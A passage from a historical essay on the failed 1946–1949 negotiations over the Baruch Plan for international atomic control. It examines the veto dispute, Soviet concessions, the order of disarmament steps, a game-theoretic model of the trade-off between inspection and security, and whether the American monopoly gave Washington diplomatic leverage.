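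Inspectors were a third difficulty. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin opposed foreign missions of any kind on Soviet soil. Inspectors would have been a real military danger to him. Even in 1949, American planners knew too little about Soviet atomic sites to assign any bombs to them. Inspectors who surveyed the uranium and visited the factories would have revealed where those sites were while only the United States had bombs.

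This is the transparency-security trade-off, in which inspection open enough to reveal cheating may also expose the inspected state to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to Moscow like a threat to its existence. The Soviets might have tolerated visits to a few declared plants, but those visits would not have uncovered a secret one.

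Finally, Gromyko would not give up the veto over punishment, which let the Soviet Union block any punishment of itself. He cited Article 27 of the UN Charter, which sets out the veto, and said that making an exception would mean assuming from the start that the great powers would be the violators. Baruch's team did assume this, sensibly, because hardly anyone else could have built a bomb in the next few years. Gromyko insisted that he too wanted violators punished, and that the only question was whether the Security Council would do it in accordance with the Charter.

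### The quarrel over the veto

Several prominent Americans thought Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if the control system broke down, so would cooperation in the United Nations, and a veto would then make little difference. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the same case to Truman in a letter of 23 July. His department published the letter on 18 September, when it seemed about to leak, according to Papers Past's *Wallace Again*. Wallace wrote that if somebody violated a treaty already in force, the other signatories would be "free to take what action they feel is necessary", including declaring war.

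Baruch answered Wallace at a press conference on 2 October. An editorial note to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* quotes him calling Wallace's account of the plan "misinformation or complete distortion". Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance had created the impasse. In December, Baruch said that only would-be violators wanted a veto.

That was a memorable line but a weak argument, since the United States had itself insisted on the veto in 1945 without planning to violate any agreement. Baruch could have made a better case by arguing that a treaty ruling out the veto in advance would give smaller countries a legal basis for joining in sanctions, and that a government thinking of cheating could not then count on a long procedural dispute.

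Even so, the report that Baruch pushed through the commission that December largely conceded Wallace's point. Kihss (1946), *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, a newspaper account of the vote, lists among the report's findings that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defense under the Charter. Countries do not need the Security Council's permission to defend themselves, so no veto could have stopped them. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch had little room to compromise on the veto because he had told the public and Congress that the issue was vital.

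The same argument applies to the Soviets. If the veto could not stop American bombers, it is unclear why Gromyko fought so hard for it. He was probably thinking about the United Nations as a whole, where the Soviet Union usually lost votes and the veto was its one legal protection. An exception for atomic energy might have led to others.

### What Stalin and Molotov conceded

Molotov spent the last months of 1946 in New York and cabled Stalin, under the code name Druzhkov, for approval of his proposals. These cables are among the few sources that show the Soviet leaders discussing the negotiations with each other. Holloway comments on them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

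Pressure for a change came from within the Soviet delegation. On 12 October one of its scientific advisers, Dmitry Skobeltsyn, wrote to Molotov and Beria that the Soviet Union was conducting a "passive defense" in the UNAEC. He warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary".

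Molotov spoke to the General Assembly the next day. He had sounded conciliatory when he arrived in New York, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he stunned the Americans by attacking the Baruch Plan and Baruch himself. He called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly, and warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". He also proposed a general reduction of armaments, with a ban on atomic weapons as its most important task. Baruch had wanted to propose general disarmament himself, but Byrnes had stopped him, so Molotov could present it as a Soviet idea.

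The Americans replied that Molotov had said nothing about control, so on 7 November he asked Stalin to let him add a fifth point. It called for permanent international control within the Security Council system, with special bodies to carry out inspections. Stalin agreed two days later. According to Holloway, Stalin's only comment on control was that inspection of ordinary arms reductions should be separate from inspection of atomic energy, because the first would be temporary and the second permanent.

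In December the Soviets made a further concession. Molotov told the Assembly that the veto would not apply to the inspectors' daily work, and Gromyko confirmed that control bodies could follow their own rules and decide by majority "in appropriate cases". On paper, the Soviet Union had now accepted permanent inspection whose daily work no single country could obstruct. It had not accepted foreign ownership of its plants or losing its veto over punishment, and it still wanted the ban to come first.

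Molotov said he made his fifth point because the Americans were using the lack of one against him. Holloway does not think the cables show that Stalin or Molotov considered an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted his own bomb and wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so it made sense to attack the Baruch Plan while offering an alternative that sounded reasonable. This seems the best reading of the cables, but it is not quite proven, because two men who had worked together for decades had no need to discuss their ultimate aims in a telegram about wording. Nobody tested the concession by asking how many inspectors Stalin would admit and to which sites.

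Molotov did gain something useful from the exercise. When the Americans submitted their own draft on reducing armaments, he suggested accepting it as a basis and amending the wording. Stalin approved on 3 December, told him to insist on certain phrases, and advised against adding new clauses, which he expected to fail. On 14 December the Assembly's First Committee unanimously adopted a resolution with most of Molotov's wording, and the full Assembly adopted it the same day. The resolution urged the Security Council to speed up work on prohibiting atomic weapons, and placed the control system "within the framework of the Security Council", where the Soviet Union had a veto. Over the following weeks, Gromyko repeatedly pointed out that the Americans had voted for this.

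### The votes of 1946 and 1948

Baruch, meanwhile, had decided to force a vote before the end of the year. On 5 December he gave the UNAEC a draft of its conclusions. Gromyko did not cable the text to Moscow until 16 December, as his *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946) shows. The next day he withdrew from the discussions, saying he needed more time to study the draft. Soviet diplomats had little freedom to act without Stalin, so he may have been waiting for instructions.

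He returned on 30 December and, unusually, spoke in English and handed out copies of his remarks. He said the clause against the veto undermined the Security Council and should be removed. He asked the commission to consider the American proposals item by item, and deliberately did not ask for a vote on his own statement. The Dutch considered proposing a separate vote on the veto clauses, to show how much everyone agreed on the rest, but dropped the idea. At 3:27 that afternoon ten members voted for the report. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Poland explained that parts of the text lacked the necessary great-power agreement.

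The two sides disagreed about more than the veto over punishments, though Kihss called it "the only major item of divergence" and described the vote as a triumph for the American plan. In February Gromyko complained to the Security Council that the American proposals were one-sided and did not ban the bomb at once. He said they also had "a number of other serious defects", the first being that they placed control under the United Nations in general and not under the Security Council.

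Writers often confuse this vote with later ones in the Security Council.

| Date | Body | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1946 | UNAEC | Adopt the first report, which endorsed the American plan | Adopted, 10 to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Approve all three of the commission's reports (American resolution) | Nine in favor, the Soviet Union and Soviet Ukraine against. Defeated by the Soviet veto |
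| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Send the three reports to the General Assembly (Canadian resolution) | Adopted, 9 to 0, with the Soviet Union and Soviet Ukraine abstaining |

Zaidi and Dafoe wrongly place the December vote in the Security Council, and Nuremberg Media makes the same mistake about Gromyko's rejection in July. A chronology held by the Dwight D. Eisenhower Library dates the Gromyko plan a month late. The mistake about December matters most, because it makes the abstentions look like a veto. No country had a veto in the UNAEC, and even in the Council an abstention did not block anything. The Soviet Union did not veto the American plan until almost eighteen months later.

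### How the talks ended

In March 1947 the Security Council asked the commission for a second report. The Soviets made new proposals that June, but the Dwight D. Eisenhower Library chronology describes their position as essentially unchanged from 1946. Both sides could truthfully say they favored both a ban and control, but they disagreed about which should come first. Gromyko held that work on inspection could take as long as necessary but should not delay the ban, while the Americans would not sign a ban until the whole control system was ready.

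By May 1948 the majority no longer wanted to continue negotiating, and the commission's third report recommended suspending the talks until the General Assembly or the great powers found a basis for agreement. The United States asked the Security Council to approve this report along with the earlier ones. In the bitter debate of 22 June, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1948), Manuilsky accused the Americans of wanting neither a ban nor effective control. Colombia's delegate said that the commission could only go back to the Assembly and account for its helplessness.

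The Soviets had opposed suspending the talks, and their veto of the plan kept the talks formally alive. Because the American resolution had failed, the Council's president, Faris el-Khouri of Syria, ruled that the suspension had failed too and that the commission was still responsible for the matter.

Canada immediately proposed sending the reports to the Assembly without approving them. Gromyko insisted that this was a substantive matter, which would have let him veto it as well, while el-Khouri and the Americans called it procedural. But Gromyko said he would not put the Council through the complicated voting such disputes had required before, and the resolution passed. Two days later the Soviet Union closed the land routes to Berlin.

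The discussions achieved little after that. In the autumn of 1948 the delegates were considering quotas for atomic production. A Soviet directive that November, which the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarizes, told the delegation that quotas were useless without a prohibition. On 29 July 1949 the commission's chairman wrote again to the UN Security Council, which put his letter on its agenda. The Soviets tested their bomb a month later.

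The argument continued after the test. According to the United Nations record, a delegate in the General Assembly still complained late in 1949, after more than three years of debate, that the Soviet plan amounted to a ban without effective enforcement. In January 1952, when both countries had bombs, the Soviet Union proposed that the ban and the control system take effect at the same time, but it still wanted limits on what the control body could interfere in.

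### What Stalin was choosing between

If Stalin had accepted the American plan, he would have had to stop his own project and hand its mines and factories to an agency in which he expected to be outvoted. The United States would have kept its bombs until the control system was working. Even after giving them up, it would have had thousands of people who had built bombs, while the Soviet Union would have had none. If the treaty had later collapsed, the Americans could probably have rearmed first. The consultants' idea of spreading plants evenly among countries would have reduced this advantage, but Soviet engineers would still have had less experience than American ones.

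In return the plan offered atomic power, which was years away, and scientific information, some of which Stalin was already getting from his spies. The most valuable part of the offer was the end of the American arsenal, but that came last. It also posed a standard commitment problem, because it depended on a future president and Congress keeping a promise made in 1946.

If Stalin refused, he could expect to have his own bomb within a few years, and in 1946 his government was aiming for early 1948. The main risk was that the United States would attack first. Suppose Stalin valued having a bomb at 1, living under the agency at 0.4 and suffering an American attack at 0. If *p* is the probability of an attack before his bomb was ready, refusing was worth 1 − *p* to him. He should have refused unless he thought an attack was more than 60 percent likely.

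These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that Washington could change Stalin's answer by making the agency more attractive or refusal more dangerous. In 1946 it did little of either. The United States had nine bombs at the end of that year, and Stalin was fairly confident that it would not attack without warning. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he did not seem to fear an arms race either, and thought he could catch up or make do with larger conventional forces. Wallace, who wanted an accord more than almost anyone in Washington, conceded that the Soviets might prefer to stall until they had caught up.

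Gromyko came to much the same conclusion. Forty years later, he was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and he added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. Holloway takes the remark from a biography that Gromyko's son published in 2009. Gromyko was recalling this in old age, and his account conveniently spares him any blame for the failure. But he had dealt with Baruch for months on Stalin's instructions, and admitting that his own disarmament proposals had no chance was hardly flattering.

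### Whether any offer would have worked

Many historians share Gromyko's view. Zaidi and Dafoe, who draw on several of them, conclude that Stalin was unlikely to agree to any form of international control and that clearer policymaking in Washington would probably not have helped. They think agreement would have required very different circumstances. For example, Stalin might have died in the autumn of 1945, and the historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that his successors could have been more accommodating. The two countries might also have had fewer disputes in Europe and Asia, or have been equal in both bombs and armies, which would have made an even trade easier to find.

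Others put more weight on the offer itself. Chace thinks that Acheson's version might have prevented the Cold War, and Oppenheimer believed that the United States should have dealt with the Soviet leaders directly. Wallace blamed Baruch's inflexibility. This criticism has some merit because Baruch made the veto a test of Soviet good faith, although the veto would have made little difference in a crisis. But the Soviets also objected to foreign ownership and intrusive inspection, both of which Acheson's plan had required.

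An earlier approach is harder to rule out. Stalin made the bomb an urgent project on 20 August 1945, three weeks before Stimson urged Truman on 11 September to go to Moscow, so even Stimson's proposal came slightly late. Bohr had proposed talks in 1944, when the Soviet project was small and the two countries were still fighting Germany together. Stalin would have had less to give up then, but also less reason to believe that the bomb would work, and his actions after Hiroshima suggest that he would have wanted one as soon as he knew it did. The case for an early approach therefore depends on how much trust it could have created, which nobody can measure now.

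A third view is that by the middle of 1946 neither government was seriously trying to reach an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe hold this view, and believe that Moscow wanted to embarrass Washington and gather information. Both sides' behavior that autumn supports it. Baruch forced a vote that he knew the Soviets would not support, and Molotov added inspection to his proposals because he was losing the argument in public. But the two governments were not necessarily equally to blame, and Skobeltsyn seems to have wanted a serious discussion of control, as did the Canadians, who worked for agreement until the end.

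The evidence for Stalin's refusal is stronger than the evidence for any missed opportunity, although most of it dates from after August 1945 and nobody ever made him a much better offer. Truman would have had trouble making one because Congress wanted safeguards before it would share any secrets, and those safeguards were the part of the plan Stalin was least likely to accept.

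## Setting the order of steps: who gives up what, and when

Even if Truman and Stalin had agreed on how a finished system of control should work, they would still have had to decide who gave up what first. The United States had bombs, factories and people who knew how to use them. The Soviet Union had a large army and a well-hidden atomic program. A government that gave up its advantages early would be vulnerable if the other then withdrew from the agreement.

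Barnard and colleagues put raw materials first but left most of the schedule to the diplomats. They thought the order of the steps might determine whether governments accepted a system of control, but would not affect how well it worked once it existed.

Baruch did not settle the schedule either. On 22 August 1946, ten weeks after his speech, his delegation asked a group of American generals and admirals for advice on it. According to the US Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946), Hancock expected to need specific proposals within three or four weeks and admitted that the delegation's thinking had "not completely jelled" on whether any bombs should remain in the world.

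### The American order

The table combines the steps that Barnard and colleagues and Baruch described. They gave no dates, and some steps could have overlapped.

| Step | Soviet Union gives up | United States gives up | If Washington then quits | If Moscow then quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks at the United Nations | Nothing | Some theory, mostly on peaceful uses | Moscow has lost nothing | Washington has its bombs and plants, but Moscow may be up to a year closer to a bomb |
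| The Authority surveys and controls raw materials | The location of its uranium, and control over it | Most of its remaining scientific secrets, and control over its own ore | Moscow has shown its mines to a country with atomic bombs | Washington has its bombs and plants, and knows where the Soviet uranium is |
| The Authority takes over production | Its reactors and plants | Oak Ridge, Hanford and the know-how to run them | Moscow may have an Authority plant to seize, but no bombs for about a year | Washington has its bombs and can take back its plants |
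| The whole system is working | Nothing more | Its bombs, Los Alamos and the design of the weapons | Each can seize the plants on its soil, but only Washington has experienced bomb-makers | The same |

The Soviet Union would have made its main sacrifice in the second and third steps, while the Americans kept their bombs until the fourth. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have abandoned the process partway through without losing much. Barnard and colleagues made much the same point to reassure American readers, in a public report that the Soviets could also read. They wrote that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position", since it would always have plants on its own soil.

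Wallace objected to this order in his July letter to Truman. He compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. The United States wanted to see both at once and would then decide whether to keep playing. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, Wallace (1946) called instead for a treaty with "a definite sequence of events". Papers Past reports that he assumed the United States had infinitely greater bargaining power than the Soviet Union, so it could presumably bind itself in advance.

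Wallace was right about the value of the two cards. American analysts had badly underestimated Soviet uranium, and a survey would have corrected their estimates. But he understated how much the Americans would have revealed in return. Barnard and colleagues thought the Authority might need to keep accounts of production at the American plants from the start. Soviet officials could have used those accounts to work out roughly how many bombs the United States was able to make, which most senators did not know.

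The United States would have given up little at first, however, because its first disclosures would have been information that its own scientists already wanted to release. In December 1945 a committee of seven Manhattan Project scientists under Richard Tolman, a physicist who later advised Baruch, had sorted the project's secrets into three classes. It wanted to release the first class immediately and the second eventually, even without international control, and to keep the third secret until there was such control. Barnard and colleagues found that the talks would need nothing from the third class and only about a third of the second.

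The timetable was also slow. Groves told the August meeting that the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. If they had begun in January 1947, the Americans would have kept some bombs until about 1952, more than two years after the first Soviet test.

He could not even be sure it would disappear. Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, only to dispose of them under a treaty. He thought the public's belief in a firm promise might be dangerous, and wanted the Joint Chiefs consulted before anyone made one. As General Ridgway understood the policy, the United States would give up its bombs only after every nation had proved its good faith at every stage. In his speech, Baruch offered to stop production and dispose of the bombs only once the control system was operating effectively. This does not support Atomic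 Archive's account of a more even exchange, in which the Americans would have reduced their arsenal a little after each stage.

Hancock saw that the treaty would have to specify who decided when a stage was complete. General Kenney suggested the Military Staff Committee, a UN body of officers from the five permanent members. He saw an advantage in preserving the veto, which this would do because the committee reported to the Security Council. Eberstadt thought the suggestion was very good for some conditions. Baruch was publicly insisting that no country should be able to veto punishment, while one of his closest aides was willing to let the United States veto the steps leading to its own disarmament. The Soviet Union could also have held up a stage, but it had less to gain from delay while the Americans still had their bombs.

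### The Soviet order

Gromyko's proposal reversed the risks.

| Step | Soviet Union gives up | United States gives up | If Washington then quits | If Moscow then quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ban takes effect | The right to make bombs | The right to make or use bombs | Moscow is back where it started | Washington still has its bombs |
| Within three months | Nothing, since it has no bombs | All its bombs | Moscow faces a country that can rebuild quickly | Washington has plants and bomb-makers but no bombs, and may not know that Moscow has quit |
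| Countries exchange information | The location of its uranium | Its industrial methods, and the location of its own ore | Moscow has revealed its deposits but learned how the American plants work | Washington has lost its bombs and many of its secrets |
| Later treaties add control | Access for inspectors, on terms still to be settled | The same | Both have lost some secrecy, but Washington can rebuild faster | The same |

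Washington objected that the United States would have to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviets. Baruch had said that before giving up "any winning weapons", a country "must have more than words to reassure it". Even inspection might not have been enough, because the Soviets might have been able to hide their work. At the August meeting, Groves said it would not be difficult to hide any of the Oak Ridge processes inside one of America's larger industrial plants.

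But a country that destroys its bombs still knows how to make them. The American stockpile grew from two bombs to nine during 1946. At that rate, replacing all nine would have taken about fifteen months, or less if the government had kept the fissile material. At the end of 1946 the Soviet Union was still more than two and a half years from its first test, so if the ban had collapsed openly at that point, the Americans would have rebuilt their arsenal long before the Soviets had a bomb. This estimate assumes that the plants were still running and that the people who had built the first bombs, some of whom had already left Los Alamos, would come back.

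Secret cheating was the more serious danger. If the Soviets had signed the ban, kept working on a bomb in secret and tested it in August 1949, the date of their actual first test, the United States would have had no bombs that day and perhaps nine by the end of 1950. It would have lost its monopoly and been behind for some months, but it could probably have caught up because the Soviet arsenal grew slowly at first.

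The ban would also have deprived the Americans of their counterweight to the Red Army within three months, and Gromyko had offered no reduction in Soviet divisions. Molotov proposed general disarmament that October, but without a schedule linking troop cuts to the atomic ban.

Because the Americans could rebuild their bombs quickly, the order of steps the Soviets proposed was also less attractive to Moscow than it looks. Barnard and colleagues observed that as long as all the plants were in the United States, other countries could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret atomic programs of their own. A ban would have removed the bombs but left the plants, so Stalin would still have had a reason to continue his program in secret.

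### How inspection could prevent a deal

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a model of two countries to attribute the failure of arms control to the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors can prove that a country is not cheating, but letting them in can also endanger it, which made them a danger to Stalin. The paper considers the usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat, incomplete because inspections could show that neither is cheating.

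In each round of the model, the first country either offers the second a share of what they are disputing or takes costly action, such as attacking it or building more weapons. The second decides whether to admit inspectors, and then whether to work secretly on a new weapon. The first may detect this work, and is more likely to if its inspectors are inside the second country.

Without a deal the second country arms, since a stronger country can demand a larger share. The first then attacks, arms in response or puts up with it. In a deal, the first offers better terms in return for restraint and withdraws them if it finds cheating. Coe and Vaynman show that restraint is possible only if

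δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that the secret work succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that the first country detects work that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the total value the deal saves by avoiding conflict and arming, which is the most the first country can offer as a reward. *W* is what conflict would be worth to the second country once it had the weapon, *V* is what it would get as punishment, and *k* is the cost of the work. The discount factor δ makes later rounds count for less. The left side is a cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. More inspection raises τ, which makes cheating less attractive. The transparency requirement is the lowest τ at which cheating is no longer worthwhile.

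There is also an upper limit on inspection, because attacking becomes more attractive to the first country as inspectors learn more. Past some point, it would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement. A deal that depends on inspectors is possible only if the amount of inspection that deters cheating is below the amount that would prompt an attack. In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors could learn only whether the country was cheating, however tempting the weapon was.

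A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose, as before, that Stalin values having a bomb at 1, living under the agency at 0.4, and being caught building a bomb at 0. If inspectors catch him with probability *t*, cheating is worth 1 − *t*, so he complies only if *t* is at least 0.6. Suppose also that the deal is worth 0.5 to Washington, that an attack without help from inspectors is worth 0.2, and that what they learn adds 0.6*t*. Washington keeps the deal only if 0.2 + 0.6*t* is no more than 0.5, which requires *t* to be at most 0.5, so no level of inspection satisfies both requirements.

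If what the inspectors learn adds only 0.4 × *t* to the value of an attack, and the other numbers stay the same, the upper limit rises to 0.75. Any level from 0.6 to 0.75 then works.

| Chance of catching a cheater (*t*) | Value of cheating to Stalin (must not exceed 0.4) | Value of attack to Washington, revealing inspection (must not exceed 0.5) | Value of attack to Washington, less revealing inspection (must not exceed 0.5) |
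|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Better-designed inspections are one way to make that change. In the first round of talks on medium-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty instead relied on more limited visits and a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type, without revealing details of permitted missiles.

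The order of steps matters for the same reason, though Coe and Vaynman do not apply their model to the plans of 1946. A list of Soviet atomic sites is more useful to a country with fifty bombs than to a country with none. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened up to inspection while the Americans still had their whole arsenal and were perhaps adding to it. Under Gromyko's, inspectors would have arrived after the bombs were gone, which was much safer for Moscow but left Washington with no protection against cheating in the meantime. Expanding inspection as the number of bombs fell might have come closer to meeting both countries' needs.

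Coe and Vaynman's model also lends some support to the American position on where to begin. Baruch wanted to start with the ore and the plants, and Gromyko with the weapons. In the model, a ban on producing fissile material is easier to check than a ban on turning it into weapons, because the plants are usually large, few and slow, while weapons work is small, quick and easy to pass off as tests of ordinary explosives.

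In a 1951 report, the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. This is the earliest Cold War document that Coe and Vaynman quote, so applying the trade-off to 1946 is partly inference, although Stalin's refusal to allow foreign missions fits it well. The trade-off was also probably not the only obstacle. In the model, the first country can offer concessions on any disputed issue in return for restraint, whereas Baruch offered only atomic energy. If living under the agency had been worth just 0.2 to Stalin, he would have complied only if *t* was at least 0.8, and even the less revealing inspections would have been too dangerous.

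### Overlapping stages

The State Department's plan of December 1945 had already allowed one stage to begin before another ended. Overlapping stages could have given the Soviets something in return at each step. For example, Hanford might have come under the Authority while the Authority's geologists were still surveying the Urals. Wallace told Truman that the Russians insisted on "a visible quid pro quo in all agreements", but Baruch's order of steps offered them little visible return until the late stages.

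Groves wanted the stages to overlap mainly to save time, and he acknowledged that this would make them harder to certify. The Military Staff Committee would probably have to accept the Authority's word that a stage was complete, because only the Authority would understand the technical details. Overlap would have made the exchange fairer but given both governments more to argue about, and the Americans would still have kept their bombs for five years.

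Eberstadt suggested applying stages to the bombs as well. The United States would first hold them in trust, then a UN force would take them over, and finally they would be destroyed. He said that risks were unavoidable and that the aim should be to keep them balanced. This was a better starting point than Ridgway's demand for proof at every stage, but handing the bombs to a UN force posed problems. Another member of the delegation warned that as long as bombs existed, a violation might give very little warning. Turner replied that existing bombs would also make it quicker to punish one. The UN force would presumably have needed orders from the Security Council, where either the United States or the Soviet Union could veto them.

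### A halt to bomb production

The United States could have stopped making bombs without waiting for a treaty. Wallace listed continued production among the American actions that made talk of peace look like "lip service", and asked how Americans would feel if only Russia had the bomb. On 4 October 1946 Tolman analyzed such a halt in a secret memorandum for Hancock.

Tolman did not expect a halt in bomb production to satisfy Moscow. According to the summary of the memorandum in *The “Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture” (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012), the Soviets could say that production was continuing in secret or that the Americans already had plenty of bombs. Tolman noted that the first complaint would at least draw attention to the need for inspection. He also warned that if the United States made much of stopping and later started again, this would have "a serious adverse effect on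 international relations".

A halt would have done little military harm. The stockpile grew by only four bombs in 1947, and Wellerstein points out that a halt would have made little difference to the number available if the plants had kept producing fissile material. But it was also a weak concession, because the United States could have quickly assembled the missing bombs at any time. Shutting down Hanford and Oak Ridge would have been a much bigger concession. The Americans could have answered Tolman's first point by inviting foreign inspectors to confirm the shutdown, but Congress was very unlikely to agree to that in 1946, and the inspectors might have learned how small the stockpile was.

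Tolman's worry about restarting production could also have been an argument for stopping it. If restarting would have embarrassed the United States, Washington would have had some reason to keep a public promise to halt, and it had offered Moscow few promises of that kind. A halt would still have left the existing bombs in American hands and would not have opened the Soviet Union to inspection.

### Spreading the plants

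Barnard and colleagues intended the "strategic balance" of plants and stockpiles among countries to guard against a breakdown of international control. The Authority would also keep the stockpiles small. Spreading the plants would have done more to reduce the American head start than any other remedy considered in 1946, because it would eventually have given the Soviet Union working plants of the same kind.

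Building the Authority's plants outside the United States would have taken years, however, and until then most of the dangerous plants would have been American. Once built, the new plants would have reduced the time the Soviet Union needed to make a bomb. Baruch estimated that another country might need several years to make one from scratch but only twelve months after seizing an Authority plant, or much less if it had prepared in secret. Distributing the plants evenly therefore meant bringing the Soviet Union closer to a bomb than it was in 1946, and relying on the Authority to notice a seizure and on other governments to act within the year.

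The two governments would also have had to agree on what counted as even. Turner expected little difficulty, since he assumed the big plants would go to the five permanent members of the Security Council. But if each of the five had received an equal share, four fifths of the world's capacity would have been in the United States, Britain, France and China. Groves wanted the Military Staff Committee to approve the location of each large plant, which would have let either side hold up construction. A fair division of plants would still have left experience uneven, because in the early years everyone who had built a bomb would have been on the American side.

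## Applying pressure without war

Stalin could reject every schedule the Americans proposed without any immediate loss. Truman might have changed that by making refusal dangerous, but he never openly tried. The evidence on whether the monopoly gave him bargaining power therefore comes from other disputes, in which all sides knew that only the United States had the bomb. The main ones are the foreign ministers' meeting in London in 1945, the quarrels over Iran and the Turkish Straits in 1946, and the Berlin blockade of 1948 to 1949.

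### London, September 1945

Byrnes went to London hoping to use the bomb as leverage but did not tie it to any particular demand. He came closest to a threat at a reception, where he told Molotov that unless the Soviets stopped stalling he would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket and let you have it". Molotov answered with jokes of his own, which American Foreign Relations, a reference work, interprets as a way of telling Byrnes that the bomb would win him nothing.

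The Soviets took a tough line in the meetings. Avey reports that Molotov did so deliberately, to show that atomic weapons would not intimidate his country. In a message to Molotov and three other colleagues that December, which Holloway cites, Stalin called this policy "tenacity and steadfastness".

The bomb seems to have made the Soviets harder to deal with in London, the opposite of what Byrnes wanted. But the meeting was a poor test of atomic threats, because Molotov could not have known what the United States would do if he refused, or which concession would satisfy it. Byrnes's joke showed that he had the bomb in mind but gave Molotov no reason to think he would use it. In November, Byrnes publicly denied that the United States was using the bomb as a diplomatic or military threat against anyone.

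### An early argument that the monopoly was worth little

In *The Atomic Bomb and Soviet-American Relations*, Wolfers considered whether the United States should use its monopoly, while it lasted, to get better terms from Moscow. The essay was a chapter of *Atomic Power and World Order*, a draft that he and four other Yale scholars circulated in February 1946. The book came out later that year as *The Absolute Weapon*, edited by Bernard Brodie, who became one of the founders of nuclear strategy.

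Wolfers first noted that the two countries were arguing over Eastern Europe and Asia, which the American public considered far away and of secondary interest. The United States would not drop atomic bombs on Russia over democracy in Eastern Europe, and the Soviet leaders knew it. Byrnes and Ernest Bevin, the British Foreign Secretary, therefore gave up very little when they promised not to use the bomb to apply pressure.

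Hinting at the bomb could still do harm. Wolfers thought that even a suspicion of atomic pressure would make the Soviets resent the Americans and resist more vigorously. The hints would also win no concessions, since nobody believed the Americans would carry out the threat.

Wolfers did not think they could trade away the monopoly either, because handing the bomb plants to the United Nations would be worth nothing to the Soviets as long as the plants stayed on American soil. He also knew of no powerful country that had voluntarily accepted such inferiority, and he expected the Soviets to match the American bomb as soon as they could. He advised treating the monopoly as a "breathing spell" in which to prepare agreements for a world where several countries had bombs, and he thought trying to obstruct Soviet parity would only increase the danger.

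The argument about far-away regions is convincing for the disputes of 1945. It is weaker for a dispute over the Soviet bomb program, since a Soviet bomb would eventually threaten American cities, which the public would hardly have considered secondary. Wolfers dealt with this mainly by assuming that parity was coming anyway. He was writing after only half a year of the monopoly, before any of the more serious confrontations.

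Brodie put more weight on the monopoly, but as a deterrent to war. Avey quotes his view that it would "dissuade the other side from accepting the gage of war unless directly attacked". Both men could be right, because a government afraid to start a war may still refuse concessions at a conference.

### Iran and the Turkish Straits

Soviet troops were due to leave Iran by 2 March 1946 but stayed. The Iranian government asked the United States for support and complained to the United Nations. It demanded that the Soviets withdraw, and they had done so by May.

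There is little sign of a threat, let alone an atomic one, behind the demand that the Soviets move their troops, even though the outcome looks like successful compellence. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, list the threats of force that nuclear-armed states have made to compel others since 1945, and they include no American threat against the Soviet Union before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviets also had an oil agreement with Iran, so they may have thought they could get what they wanted without an army there. The bomb may have added to Stalin's reluctance to quarrel with his former allies over Iran, but it isn't needed to explain the withdrawal.

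When the Iranians later reneged on the oil agreement, Stalin did not send the troops back in, which is slightly better evidence that the atomic bomb made him cautious.

Moscow pressed Turkey several times in 1945 and 1946 for control of the Turkish Straits, the passage between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. On 7 August 1946 it sent a note asking to revise the treaty that governed the straits, and it moved modest forces in the region. Turkey refused, with American and British support, and after a short exchange the Soviets dropped the subject.

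In the dispute over the Turkish Straits, the Americans needed only to deter Stalin. Their support for Turkey probably counted for more because they had the bomb. However, Stalin had moved only modest forces, so he may never have intended to fight for the Straits, and Turkey also had Britain's support.

Avey finds the same pattern elsewhere. On 16 August 1945, ten days after Hiroshima, Stalin asked Truman for an occupation zone in Japan, writing that Russian public opinion would be offended without one. Truman refused. On 27 August the Soviet military forbade its forces to send any ship or plane towards Hokkaido, the northernmost main island, to avoid conflicts with the allies. The Soviets also asked for a role in running Italy's former colonies and accepted an American refusal.

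One can easily give the bomb too much credit for Stalin's restraint, as the case of Greece shows. He limited his help to the Greek Communists and in 1945 advised them against fighting the monarchy. Avey argues that he did so because he recognized the West's leading role there. Stalin was often cautious for his own reasons, and he might have acted much the same way if the Manhattan Project had failed.

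### The Berlin blockade

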